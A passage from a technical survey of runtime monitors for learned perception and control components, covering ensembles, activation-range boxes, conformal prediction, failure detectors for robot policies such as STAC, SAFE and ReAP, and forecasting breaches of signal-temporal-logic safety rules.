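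Suppose three copies look at a strange road sign. One gives "60 limit" a probability of 0.99, another gives "80 limit" 0.99, and the third gives "no overtaking" 0.99. A monitor on any one of them would accept the answer. Averaged over the three copies, each class gets only about 0.33, so the same monitor would raise an alarm. It could also use the *entropy* of the averaged probabilities,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

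which is about 1.1 here and would be below 0.1 if all three agreed on the same sign.

Five networks need about five times the computing time of one, which is a serious drawback on a vehicle. They also share the same training data, including its gaps. If every training image of a sign was taken in daylight, all five networks may misread the sign at night in the same way, and the ensemble will be as confident as a single network.

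### The range of internal activations

Henzinger and colleagues monitor activations inside the network instead of its output. To build the monitor, they run the training images through the trained network and record the activations of one or more late layers, leaving out misclassified images. They group the recorded activations for each class into clusters and store the lowest and highest value of every neuron in each cluster. These ranges form a "box" with one dimension for each neuron in the layer.

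In operation, the monitor checks whether the new activations fall inside one of the boxes for the class the network has chosen, and raises an alarm if they don't. In one small example, a layer has two neurons, and the training inputs of one class produced values from 0 to 0.04 in the first and from 0.27 to 0.39 in the second. If the network assigns a new input to this class while the first neuron is at 0.3, the monitor rejects the answer, however high the softmax probability is.

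The monitor never rejects an input that went into building the boxes. But it can accept a strange input, because a box also contains combinations of values that never occurred in training. Clustering reduces this empty space by replacing one large box with several small ones. When false alarms are the bigger problem, developers can enlarge the boxes. In a test with a network trained on five of the ten handwritten digits, enlarging the boxes by 9 percent removed all false alarms.

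Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor by training networks on some classes of a data set and then testing them on all the classes. They report that softmax thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes. Their monitor took less than a millisecond per image, but it needs plenty of data. The German traffic sign data set has fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few to fill out the ranges, so they used coarser clusters and made the boxes 10 percent larger.

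The original monitor gives only a yes or no, which makes it hard to compare with other methods. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, turned the answer into a score by counting how many values lie outside their ranges in the closest box. They also monitor earlier layers that process small patches of the image. Their best versions calculate this score for every class k and weight it by the softmax probability of that class:

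score = Σ pₖ × (score for class k)

They compared it with the highest softmax probability on a standard benchmark, where each network is trained on one set of photographs. "Far" images are of a very different kind, such as textures, and "near" images are photographs that resemble the training data but show other classes. The figures are the chance, in percent, that the monitor scores a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, where guessing would give 50.

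| Training data | Far: highest probability | Far: weighted boxes | Near: highest probability | Near: weighted boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 94.5 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.8 | 88.7 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| ImageNet-200 | 90.1 | 94.8 | 83.3 | 83.6 |
| ImageNet-1K | 85.2 | 95.1 | 76.0 | 78.6 |

The boxes are clearly better than the old baseline at spotting far images. For near images, the baseline is almost as good, and on CIFAR-100 it is slightly better. Without the softmax weights, the boxes do worse than the baseline on near images in three of the four rows, so part of their success comes from the signal they were meant to improve on. Their advantage on near images is larger with two transformers, a newer type of network, where they beat the baseline by 6 and 9 points.

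Yahiaoui and colleagues were testing their own method, but another method, SCALE, outperformed it on ImageNet-1K for both far and near images. The comparison covers only methods that developers can add to a single finished network, so it doesn't show how an ensemble of separately trained networks would do. It also measures how well a monitor detects unfamiliar images rather than wrong answers.

### A set of labels instead of one

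Developers cannot tell from any of these signals how many errors to expect at a given threshold. In *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021) therefore combine the network's internal representation with conformal prediction. The rain test used this method to compute p-values for whole images, but here each possible label gets its own p-value.

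They first train a network to turn each input into a short list of numbers, an *embedding*, in which inputs of the same class lie close together. One way to do this is with a *siamese network*, two identical copies that process a pair of inputs and produce embeddings r₁ and r₂. If d is the distance between them, training minimises

s × d + (1 − s) × max(0, m − d)

where s is 1 if the inputs belong to the same class and 0 if they don't. (The paper prints these two values the wrong way round.) A pair from the same class is pulled together. A pair from different classes is pushed apart until the distance reaches the margin m, after which training leaves it alone. A *triplet network* does something similar with three inputs at a time, two from one class and one from another.

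The nonconformity score now measures how strange an input would be if a certain label were correct. In the simplest version, the monitor stores only the centre of each class and calculates

α(x, y) = distance to the centre of class y / distance to the nearest other centre

Suppose a sign lies 2 units from the centre of the "60 limit" class and 5 units from the centre of the next nearest class, "80 limit". The score for "60 limit" is 2/5 = 0.4, and the score for "80 limit" is 5/2 = 2.5. The monitor turns each score into a p-value as before, using calibration examples scored with their true labels.

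The monitor then outputs every label whose p-value is above a chosen *significance level* ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the p-values for three road signs are 0.62, 0.08 and 0.01. The first two labels remain, so the monitor raises an alarm, although the first is much more likely than the second. If ε were 0.10, only the first would remain, and the monitor would accept it. If ε were 0.005, all three would remain. If no label remains, the monitor reports that none is probable. Boursinos and Koutsoukos suggest that this may indicate an unfamiliar input.

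At a level ε, the monitor's set of possible labels should omit the true label in at most a share ε of cases, as long as new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration examples. A lower level means fewer errors but more alarms. For a real photograph of a 60 km/h sign, the set contained the limits 50, 60 and 80 at a level of 0.001. The monitor dropped 80 at 0.004 and 50 at 0.006, leaving only the correct answer.

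### Traffic signs, a robot and five voices

Boursinos and Koutsoukos tested the method on three tasks. The first data set contains 26,640 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The second comes from a robot that follows the walls of a room using 24 ultrasound sensors and chooses one of four movements. The third contains 7,501 one-second recordings of five political leaders. The researchers added noises such as a running tap to the recordings, and the network has to recognise the speaker. They kept a tenth of each data set for testing.

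The table shows the results for the siamese network with class centres. An error means that the true label was missing from the set.

| Task | Errors at ε = 0.01 | Several labels at ε = 0.01 | Errors at ε = 0.02 | Several labels at ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 1.2% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Robot | 0.2% | 45.8% | 1.5% | 13.4% |
| Speakers | 1.5% | 14.8% | 1.9% | 7.1% |

The error rates are close to the chosen levels, though three of the six are slightly above them. These differences could easily be due to chance. Among roughly 750 test recordings, an error rate of 1.5 percent is about eleven errors, compared with the seven or eight allowed at the chosen level.

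The number of alarms varies much more. The robot takes nine readings a second, so even at ε = 0.02 there would be more than one alarm a second. In 2020, Boursinos and Koutsoukos used an ordinary classifier for the same robot, and it chose the right movement in only 86.8 percent of test cases. A monitor can't make such a component reliable, so to keep errors near one percent it must hand over a large share of the decisions.

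Developers can also set the level automatically, as the lowest ε at which no calibration example has several labels. This gave 0.038 for the signs, 0.062 for the robot and 0.043 for the speakers. The monitor then never listed several labels for a test input, but the error rates rose to 3.8, 7.1 and 4.0 percent. Some of these errors may be empty sets, which would also cause an alarm, but Boursinos and Koutsoukos don't count them separately. The rest are unnoticed failures. This setting suits a system that can tolerate a known error rate, but the monitor loses most of its ability to flag uncertain inputs.

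Another option is to collect more data. *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Learning Enabled Components*, a dissertation on the same methods, describes a feedback loop that takes a new sensor reading when a prediction is uncertain and uses it to refine the prediction. This makes sense for a moving car because a sign usually becomes easier to read as the car gets closer.

The special training for the embedding saves memory and time but does not reduce errors, at least on traffic signs. The monitor had a 1 percent error rate at ε = 0.01 and never listed more than one label when it used an ordinary classifier's activations and a score based on the nearest training examples. None of the specially trained networks did as well. But this version used 1.4 gigabytes of memory and took 24 milliseconds per image, while the siamese network with class centres used 38 megabytes and took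 0.6 milliseconds. Class centres worked badly with the ordinary activations, and the monitor then listed several labels for 71.8 percent of the signs.

In the 2020 experiments, Boursinos and Koutsoukos calculated nonconformity scores from both internal activations and softmax probabilities, so the two can be compared directly. For traffic signs at ε = 0.01, scores from the activations left several labels for 2 to 5 percent of images, and scores from softmax did so for 7 to 9 percent, with error rates around 1 percent in both cases. So the activations contained useful information that the final probabilities had lost. On the robot, the results were mixed. The best and worst scores both used activations and left several labels for 44 and 94 percent of inputs, respectively, with the softmax scores in between.

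All these tests used familiar data, so they don't show whether an unfamiliar input produces an empty set. One of the scores makes this doubtful because it ignores distance. It counts how many of the k nearest training examples have a different label from the one under test. An image could be far from all the training data and still get a perfect score of zero for a label if its k nearest neighbours all had that label.

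### Objects that a detector misses

In the traffic sign data, every image shows a sign, and the network only has to identify which one. A car first has to find the sign. An *object detector* does this by drawing boxes around the objects in an image and giving each box a class and a confidence. It can therefore fail in ways a classifier can't. Cheng and colleagues list four kinds of error: a missed object, a ghost object that isn't there, a wrong class and a wrong size.

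For a ghost or a wrong class, the detector outputs a box, and a monitor can check the detector's confidence in it. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box to check, and the output looks the same as it would on an empty road. Lowering the detector's threshold may recover some objects from candidates that scored below it, but this also produces more ghosts and won't recover an object that left no trace in the candidates. Prediction sets don't help either, since they need an object to label.

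The monitor then has to look for evidence elsewhere. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) tried to predict misses from the driving conditions. They ran a published detector on images from a large driving dataset and recorded whether it missed an object in each image, along with the weather, type of scene, time of day and measures of image quality such as brightness and blur. Their monitor used 6,127 images to learn ten groups of conditions, each with a rule that people can read. It classed two groups as unreliable, one of them dark city streets on clear nights.

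They excluded these two groups from the conditions in which the car may drive, and tested several monitors on new images from the remaining conditions. The table gives shares of all test images:

| Monitor | Missed object, alarm | Missed object, no alarm | No missed object, alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5% | 29.0% | 20.8% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
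| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Readable rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

(The first two columns should add up to the same total in every row, but the totals range from 40 to 47 percent, so small differences mean little.)

Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that naive Bayes and the decision tree did no better than random alarms. Their own monitor rarely disturbs the driving, but it also catches very few misses. They claim in their abstract that it increases safety more than other monitors do, yet it came last on their own measure of safety gain (the first column). They argue that little was left to gain once they had excluded the bad conditions. But the detector still missed something in about 40 percent of the images, which is hard to reconcile with that argument, although many of the missed objects probably posed no danger. In a separate test that counted only dangerous misses of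 a stopped car ahead, their monitor caught none.

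## Checking how a trained policy behaves

A policy's mistakes are harder to locate than a detector's. If a detector misses a pedestrian, anyone can see the mistake in the image. But a robot arm may reach around a cup on the left although its teacher always went around on the right, and that isn't wrong if it gets the cup. Often nobody can tell whether a movement was good until the task ends, so developers can judge whether a rollout succeeded but have no correct action to compare each step against.

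A policy's actions affect what it observes next. If a gripper closes a moment too early, it knocks the cup, and the next camera image shows a tilted cup that may not appear anywhere in the training data. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake. Even without this effect, the risk of failure grows with the length of a run. If a policy had a 1 percent chance of an unrecoverable error at each step, it would complete about 13 percent of 200-step runs.

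A monitor that checks only whether states and actions are familiar can miss a new situation. In training, the car with the emergency brake has often braked hard at 60 km/h, 40 metres from an obstacle. On an icy road, the distance, speed and braking force may all be the same, but the car hardly slows down. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) therefore define familiarity over *transitions*, the steps from one state to the next. If P(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a transition counts as out-of-distribution when this probability differs between training and operation. They also want a monitor to react when the policy enters a state that it rarely visited in training, since it has little experience of what comes next.

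### Changed observations and changed dynamics

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of anomaly that a policy can meet. A *sensory* anomaly, such as a smudge on the camera lens, changes what the policy observes but not the environment's dynamics, P(s′|s, a). A *semantic* anomaly, such as different gravity or an icy road, changes the dynamics. The rain that misled the braking controller was a sensory anomaly, because it changed only the images.

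A semantic anomaly resembles concept shift, which a monitor that uses only images cannot detect. A monitor of transitions has a better chance of detecting it, because the next state arrives a fraction of a second later and can be compared with the predicted one. However, it can't always distinguish the two kinds of anomaly. If an arm appears in the wrong place, either the motor or the camera may be faulty, and switching to a second camera helps only if the fault is in the first camera.

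### From rollouts to an alarm

To build a monitor, developers usually run the finished policy many times in normal conditions, keep the successful rollouts, and compute a score at every step. A single alarm is enough to interrupt a run, so only the highest score in each rollout matters for false alarms. Suppose the developers have 100 successful rollouts and accept false alarms in 5 percent of runs. They take the highest score from each rollout, sort these 100 scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the 95th, so that only five of the rollouts would have raised an alarm. In operation, the monitor computes the same score at each step and raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold.

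Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, define the timing formally. Let τₜ be everything the robot has observed and done up to time t, s(τₜ) the score, and δ the threshold. The detection time is the first moment at which the score exceeds the threshold:

T = inf{t : s(τₜ) > δ}

If the monitor never raises an alarm, T is infinite. With H as the time limit for the task, the two quantities to keep low are

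false alarm rate = P(T ≤ H | the run succeeds)

mean detection time = E[T | the run fails and T ≤ H]

A monitor that catches one failure early and misses all the others would score well on these two measures alone, because missed failures don't enter the average. A fair comparison also needs the *detection rate*, P(T ≤ H | the run fails), which is one minus the miss rate. T is measured from the start of the run, not from the onset of the problem, so someone has to mark when each failure began to find out whether an alarm came early enough. If the alarm came before the failure began, the time between them is its *lead time*.

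Even in a successful run, a robot may look riskier while grasping an object than while moving through the air, so a threshold that changes during the run can be more precise. It is also easier to set wrongly. If developers allow 5 percent false alarms separately at each moment, a successful run has many chances to cross the threshold, and far more than 5 percent of runs may do so. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a band that accounts for the largest deviation along each successful run. On one robot policy, the band reached a *balanced accuracy* of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for limits set separately at each moment. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, and guessing gives 0.5.

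This band depends on the fraction of the run completed, which can't be calculated until the run ends. During the run, a robot would have to use an estimate of the run's length, such as the time limit. When Liu and colleagues used elapsed time instead of this fraction, balanced accuracy fell to 0.65.

### Predicting the next state

For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the most direct score compares what happened with what should have happened. Haider and colleagues built such a monitor, PEDM, in 2023. They train several neural networks on transitions from the training environment to predict the next state from the current state and action. If f is the prediction, the score in its simplest form is

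‖sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ)‖

On the icy road, f might predict that the car will slow from 60 to 55 km/h in the next half second. If the car is still going 59 km/h by then, the prediction error is large. The monitor doesn't need recorded failures or a definition of failure.

This score works well for sudden, large changes, but Nasvytis and colleagues expected it to fail for disturbances that persist over time. A smudged lens, for example, shifts every reading in a similar way. Each error may be no larger than ordinary sensor noise, so a monitor that checks each step separately misses it, even though the errors form a clear pattern over many steps. To test this, they trained policies with random noise. During each test run, they kept the noise equally strong but made each value depend on an earlier one.

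They also built DEXTER, a monitor for such patterns. From the last ten states, it calculates many statistics for each dimension, such as the number of peaks, the median and the correlation between successive values. It then scores how unusual these statistics are with *isolation forests*, collections of decision trees that split the data at random values. An unusual point tends to end up alone after few splits, so a short path through the trees means a high score.

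A cumulative sum adds up either score's excess over its normal average, as in the rain monitor, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold set to give false alarms in 1 percent of normal episodes. The table shows results for Cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole. AUROC is the probability that a random abnormal step gets a higher score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Detection times are in steps, and an undetected anomaly counts as the full episode of about 200 steps. The ranges cover different kinds or strengths of anomaly.

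| Anomaly | AUROC, next-state error | AUROC, DEXTER | Detection time, next-state error | Detection time, DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe changes to actions or physics | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.55 to 0.71 | 1 to 3 | 50 to 200 |
| Minor changes to actions or physics | 0.59 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 76 to 200 | 42 to 48 |
| Correlated noise in observations | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.81 to 0.93 | 79 to 199 | 13 to 23 |
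| Correlated noise in the dynamics | 0.56 to 0.66 | 0.73 to 0.88 | 33 to 125 | 17 to 38 |

Nasvytis and colleagues conclude that combining the two might work best, and the table supports this. *Next-state error* detects a strong push within three steps, while DEXTER needs a window of ten states to collect enough data. *DEEDEE* (2025) later replaced DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two, which suggests that many anomalies affect rollouts in similar ways.

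A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. On Reacher, a simulated arm, next-state error had an AUROC of 0.98 for a severe constant error in the actions. With the threshold set for 1 percent false alarms, its average detection time was 192 steps, so it missed most of these anomalies or caught them near the end of the run.

The 1 percent false alarm rate is also a target, not a measured result. In the published algorithm, the cumulative sum may fall below zero during calibration, but in operation the monitor resets it to zero when that happens. Resets can raise the sum but never lower it. If the program follows the published version, the threshold calibrated without resets is too low, and the true false alarm rate is probably above 1 percent.

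Prashant and colleagues score transitions with five variational autoencoders trained to reconstruct the next state, with the current state as extra input. An autoencoder should reconstruct a next state well only if that state often followed the current one in training. The monitor raises an alarm only if all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold based on errors from ordinary runs. It can therefore react to both changed dynamics and rarely visited states.

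The detector was tested on four simulated tasks with 2,000 episodes each, half of them in the unchanged environment. For changed dynamics, its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM and 0.66 to 0.71 for DEXTER. But when the policy's actions were disturbed at random, DEXTER did better on three of the four tasks. The paper describes the detection rate as guaranteed, but the detector was calibrated only on familiar transitions. Such calibration can limit false alarms, but it provides no information about how large the errors on unfamiliar transitions will be.

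The same experiments show why a policy's own certainty is a poor substitute for the autoencoders. UBOOD, an earlier monitor that uses the policy's uncertainty about its future reward, detected rarely visited states about as well as they did. But when the physics of a simulated four-legged robot changed, its AUROC was 0.38, worse than guessing. Its reward estimates had been learned in the old environment, and its uncertainty about them stayed low after they were no longer valid.

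All these results come from small simulated worlds, and the monitors only had to detect that something had changed. The figures don't show how often the change made the policy fail.

### Comparing successive plans

Researchers have gone further with robot policies trained by imitation learning, where they can record whether each attempt at a task succeeds. Many of these policies plan several movements at once. A *diffusion policy*, for example, starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of movements, called an *action chunk*. The robot makes the first few movements, observes again and plans a new chunk that overlaps with the old one. If the old chunk moves the gripper left during the next half second and the new chunk moves it right, the policy may be unreliable in that situation.

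Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes Sentinel, a monitor based on this idea. Comparing single plans would cause needless alarms, because a policy that knows two good ways around a cup may switch between them by chance. Sentinel's consistency check, STAC, therefore samples many plans each time and compares the two sets:

score = D(plans made at time t, plans made at time t + k)

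D is a statistical distance between the old and new plans, calculated over the period both sets cover. The distance is small if half of the plans in each set go left, even if the robot happens to switch sides, but large if nearly all the old plans go left and nearly all the new ones go right.

A policy can also fail while acting consistently, such as by repeatedly closing its gripper beside a box. Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model, a general model trained on images and text, to check camera images for progress on the task. This model is much slower than STAC, but there is usually more time to react when a robot is making no progress than when it is moving erratically.

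Agia tested Sentinel on diffusion policies that pushed a T-shaped block, covered an object and closed a box in simulation, and on a real robot that tucked in a chair. Neither part of Sentinel needs recorded failures.

Later tests of STAC by other groups were much less encouraging. Liu and colleagues used it on π₀, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA) that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The test covered 60 failed and 90 successful runs of ten simulated household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Averaged over five threshold settings, STAC caught 94 percent of the failures, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.58, which means that it also raised an alarm in about 78 percent of the successful runs. The thresholds were set to keep that rate between 5 and 25 percent.

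Bhardwaj and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.48 for STAC with another VLA, π₀.₅, so it did no better than chance at distinguishing failed runs from successful ones. Both groups were promoting monitors of their own, and both left out Sentinel's progress check. Neither used the diffusion policies that Agia had used. Still, the results suggest that changing plans may be a normal part of successful behaviour for some policies. STAC also takes much more computation, because the policy has to produce many plans instead of one. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a plan took 224 milliseconds with STAC and 67 without it.

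### Reading progress from the policy's activations

A VLA's activations may also show whether a run is going well. SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) trains a small network on these activations to predict whether the run will fail. One version scores each moment separately, while another also uses earlier moments. Both need recordings of failed runs. FAIL-Detect (Xu et al., 2025) instead learns what is normal in successful runs and scores how far a new run departs from it.

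Bhardwaj and colleagues also use only successful runs, but they look for one specific quantity, the progress of the task. If a successful run lasts T steps, they label step t with the share of time remaining,

ζ = 1 − t/T

which falls from 1 to 0. They then fit a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations z that estimates this share:

ζ̂ = w·z + b

The score compares the estimate with the share that should remain at this point if μ is the average length of a successful run:

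s = ζ̂ − (1 − t/μ)

Suppose successful runs take 100 steps on average. After 60 steps, 0.4 of the task should remain. If the probe estimates that 0.7 remains, the robot is 0.3 behind schedule, and the monitor raises an alarm when that gap exceeds the threshold. It raises no alarm when the robot is ahead of schedule.

The experiments ran π₀.₅ on six tasks in simulation, with 300 successful runs for training and calibration and 600 new runs for evaluation, half of which were failures. SAFE received an additional 300 failed runs. The table also includes Robometer, a vision-language model that estimates progress from video, fine-tuned on the same data as SAFE. The detection rate is measured at a threshold that gives 5 percent false alarms, and the detection time is the average share of the run that had elapsed when the alarm went off.

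| Monitor | Needs failed runs | AUROC for whole runs | Detection rate | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 0.91 | 64% | 0.60 |
| SAFE, each moment separately | Yes | 0.93 | 77% | 0.75 |
| SAFE with memory | Yes | 0.92 | 72% | 0.53 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.92 | 72% | 0.56 |

The probe performs nearly as well as monitors trained on failures, but it misses more than a third of failures at this threshold. It had caught 19 percent of them by the middle of the run, compared with 37 percent for SAFE with memory. However, it is much faster than Robometer, taking 0.026 milliseconds rather than about 550.

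One reason for caution is that the score rises for as long as a run continues, because the expected share keeps falling with the clock. Failed runs tend to last longer, since a run counts as failed when it hasn't succeeded by the time limit. A plain timer would therefore separate failures from successes to some extent, and the published comparison doesn't include one. But the activations clearly contribute something, because the AUROC varied between models when Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the same probe, with the same clock, to each model's activations. It was 0.93 for π₀.₅ in that comparison and ranged from 0.61 to 0.88 for the other models.

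On a real robot arm, they tested six tasks with ten successful and ten failed runs each. They marked when each failure began and measured how well the monitors separated the moments before it from those after. They report an average AUROC of 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect. However, a simple average of their figures for the six tasks gives 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for FAIL-Detect, so the probe's claimed lead is uncertain.

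The probe did especially badly on pouring coffee beans, with an AUROC of only 0.26. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to random spills that take up little of the image. The probe also measures only progress, which stays normal when a robot spills a few beans and carries on. But when they left this task out of the probe's training, the AUROC rose to 0.84, and small spills can't explain that difference. With only ten failures per task, single results like this one are unreliable.

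### Judging a planned movement before the robot makes it

Activations describe the present situation, but a robot may still look fine when it plans a movement that will knock over a glass. Liu and colleagues therefore combine a monitor of the current image with a forecast of the planned movement's outcome.

The first step is to train a *detector* on successful and failed runs. The detector reduces the camera images at time t to a short list of numbers, zₜ, from which it computes a risk between 0 and 1. The target risk is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed run, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. This label is crude, since a robot may be doing well until it suddenly drops something, but it avoids treating the harmless start of a failed run as a failure.

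They then freeze the detector and train a *predictor*. It receives zₜ and the next H planned movements and predicts zₜ₊ₕ, the list that the detector would produce after those movements. For most policies, H is ten. The detector's final layer then turns the prediction into a future risk. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk exceeds its own threshold:

current risk at t ≥ δ₁, or predicted risk at t + H ≥ δ₂

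ReAP resembles next-state prediction but uses the forecast differently. PEDM compares its prediction with the state that follows and measures the error. ReAP takes its prediction as correct and checks whether the predicted state looks like a failure, so it can warn before the robot moves. Unlike a monitor of a stated safety rule, ReAP doesn't need anyone to write down what counts as a failure.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the predictor uses the plan by replacing the planned movements with movements from another run of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67. When they trained it without any information about the movements, it reached 0.60.

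The main comparison used the LIBERO tasks with two policies, π₀ and OpenVLA, an older VLA that fails more often. The table gives averages over the same five threshold settings as for STAC. The false alarm rates follow from the published detection counts and balanced accuracies. Lead times are shares of run length, and a minus sign means the alarm came after the failure began. FIPER (Römer et al., 2025) combines unusual observations with uncertainty about the planned movements.

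| Monitor | Needs failed runs | OpenVLA: detection rate | False alarms | Lead time | π₀: detection rate | False alarms | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 94% | 78% | 7.6% |
| FAIL-Detect | No | 30% | 24% | −7.4% | 84% | 12% | −9.7% |
| FIPER | No | 68% | 7% | −48.7% | 85% | 12% | −17.7% |
| SAFE, each moment separately | Yes | 49% | 12% | −5.0% | 84% | 11% | −1.9% |
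| SAFE with memory | Yes | 16% | 11% | 10.0% | 90% | 16% | −5.7% |
| ReAP | Yes | 81% | 27% | 8.1% | 78% | 5% | 4.5% |

ReAP is the only monitor in the table that, on average, warned before the failure with both policies and left most successful runs uninterrupted. Its average lead was about 43 camera frames with OpenVLA and 24 with π₀, in failed runs that lasted 535 frames. These figures are approximate because a vision-language model estimated when each failure began, and they cover only the failures each monitor caught. On π₀, ReAP caught fewer failures than any other monitor in the table.

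With OpenVLA, ReAP would interrupt more than a quarter of the successful runs, partly because either of its two components can raise an alarm. In one test, with each component set to allow 15 percent false alarms, the combined monitor caught 62 of 75 failures but also raised alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs. Requiring both components to agree would have reduced the false alarms to 6, but the monitor would have caught only 41 failures. It would have missed the 17 failures that only the predictor recognised, losing much of the benefit of looking ahead.

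The comparison with SAFE depends partly on the training labels. Liu and colleagues trained SAFE with their own rising labels, which made it raise alarms earlier. SAFE's original labels mark every moment of a failed run as a failure. The version of SAFE without memory reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on OpenVLA with those labels, slightly above ReAP's 0.77. But on average its first alarm came when more than 90 percent of the run was over (counting a missed failure as 100 percent), which leaves little time for a safer controller to take over.

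The ReAP monitor was also tested on a real two-armed robot, with 40 runs for each of three tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. FAIL-Detect did almost as well with the plates, at 0.89, and FIPER equalled ReAP with the cubes, though neither was trained on failures. The robot kept running after every alarm so that all the monitors could be compared on the same runs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many failures a timely stop would have prevented.

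Monitors that learn from failed runs may also work less well when a robot fails in a new way. Liu and colleagues expect that ReAP's performance on new tasks may depend on how many kinds of failure its training covered. When they left three of the ten LIBERO tasks out of its training, its balanced accuracy on those tasks with OpenVLA was only 0.68, even though they had set the thresholds with successful runs of the same three tasks. SAFE did no better, scoring 0.65 in the version without memory.

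Bhardwaj and colleagues got a more encouraging result with π₀.₅. They trained the monitors on three of their six simulated tasks at a time and tested them on the other three. The progress probe's AUROC for whole runs hardly changed, at 0.90, and SAFE's stayed at 0.86 to 0.90. FAIL-Detect's fell from 0.90 to 0.63. It learns only what is normal for the tasks in its training data, so it scores a new task as unfamiliar even when the robot performs it well.

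## Predicting the breach of a safety rule

An alarm about a new task that the robot performs well does not improve safety. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) see this as a general weakness of monitors that look for inputs unlike any in the training data. A learned component may handle such inputs well, and the system may stay safe even when a component makes an error. They therefore propose to forecast whether the system is about to break a stated safety rule, with a method that should stay reliable on unfamiliar data.

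They illustrate this with Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, using a small network as the controller. They changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting. In many settings, the movements no longer resembled those from training, yet the pole stayed up. The controller coped with changes in the pole's mass but did worse as gravity increased.

### Writing the rule as a number

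Lin and colleagues write the rule in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. Every STL formula has a *robustness value* ρ, which is positive if the system keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. For a car that must stay more than c metres from every obstacle during the next H steps, the value is

ρ = (smallest distance to any obstacle during those steps) − c

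If c is 2 metres and the distances over five steps are 9, 7, 5, 3.5 and 2.8 metres, ρ is 0.8. If the last distance is 1.5 metres instead, ρ is −0.5.

More complicated rules use the same arithmetic. "Always" takes the lowest value over a period, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. Engineers can also write rules such as "drive slowly until the obstacle is far enough away".

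The size of ρ is harder to interpret when a rule combines different quantities. For the pole, Lin and colleagues take the smaller of 12 − |angle in degrees| and 2.4 − |cart position|. The second term never exceeds 2.4, so the angle has no effect on ρ until the pole leans by more than 9.6 degrees. The sign of ρ is still correct, but a pole that is tipping over quickly can have the same ρ as an upright one.

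### From a forecast to an alarm

At each step, the monitor takes the car's last five states (position, speed and heading) and uses a neural network to predict the next five. From these it computes a predicted robustness value ρ̂. Because the prediction may be too optimistic, the monitor subtracts a margin C and raises an alarm if

ρ̂ − C < 0

Five steps later, the monitor uses the car's actual path to compute the true ρ for those steps. It stores the error ρ̂ − ρ, which is positive if the forecast was too optimistic. If the developers accept that the error exceeds the margin C in 10 percent of forecasts, C is the value that 90 percent of the stored errors stay below. When ρ̂ is 0.8 metres, the monitor raises an alarm if C is 1 metre but not if C is 0.5 metres.

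Unlike most monitors, this one gets the ground truth after a short delay, because its forecasts concern a future that soon arrives.

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) had already combined such forecasts with a margin, computed once from calibration runs. That margin is valid only if operation resembles calibration. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) widened it to allow for a limited change. Developers must specify how far the distribution of runs in operation can be from the calibration distribution. One measure is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the accepted error rate is 0.1 and the distance is at most 0.08, the margin has to cover 98 percent of the calibration errors instead of 90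 (slightly more when there are few calibration runs). The distance has to be smaller than the accepted error rate, and developers can rarely know it before they have seen the new conditions.

### Adjusting the margin during operation

Lin and colleagues instead adjust the margin as the car drives, with a method from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The target error rate δ stays fixed, but the monitor uses a working level δₜ, and the margin covers a share 1 − δₜ of the stored errors. After each check, the level changes:

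δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

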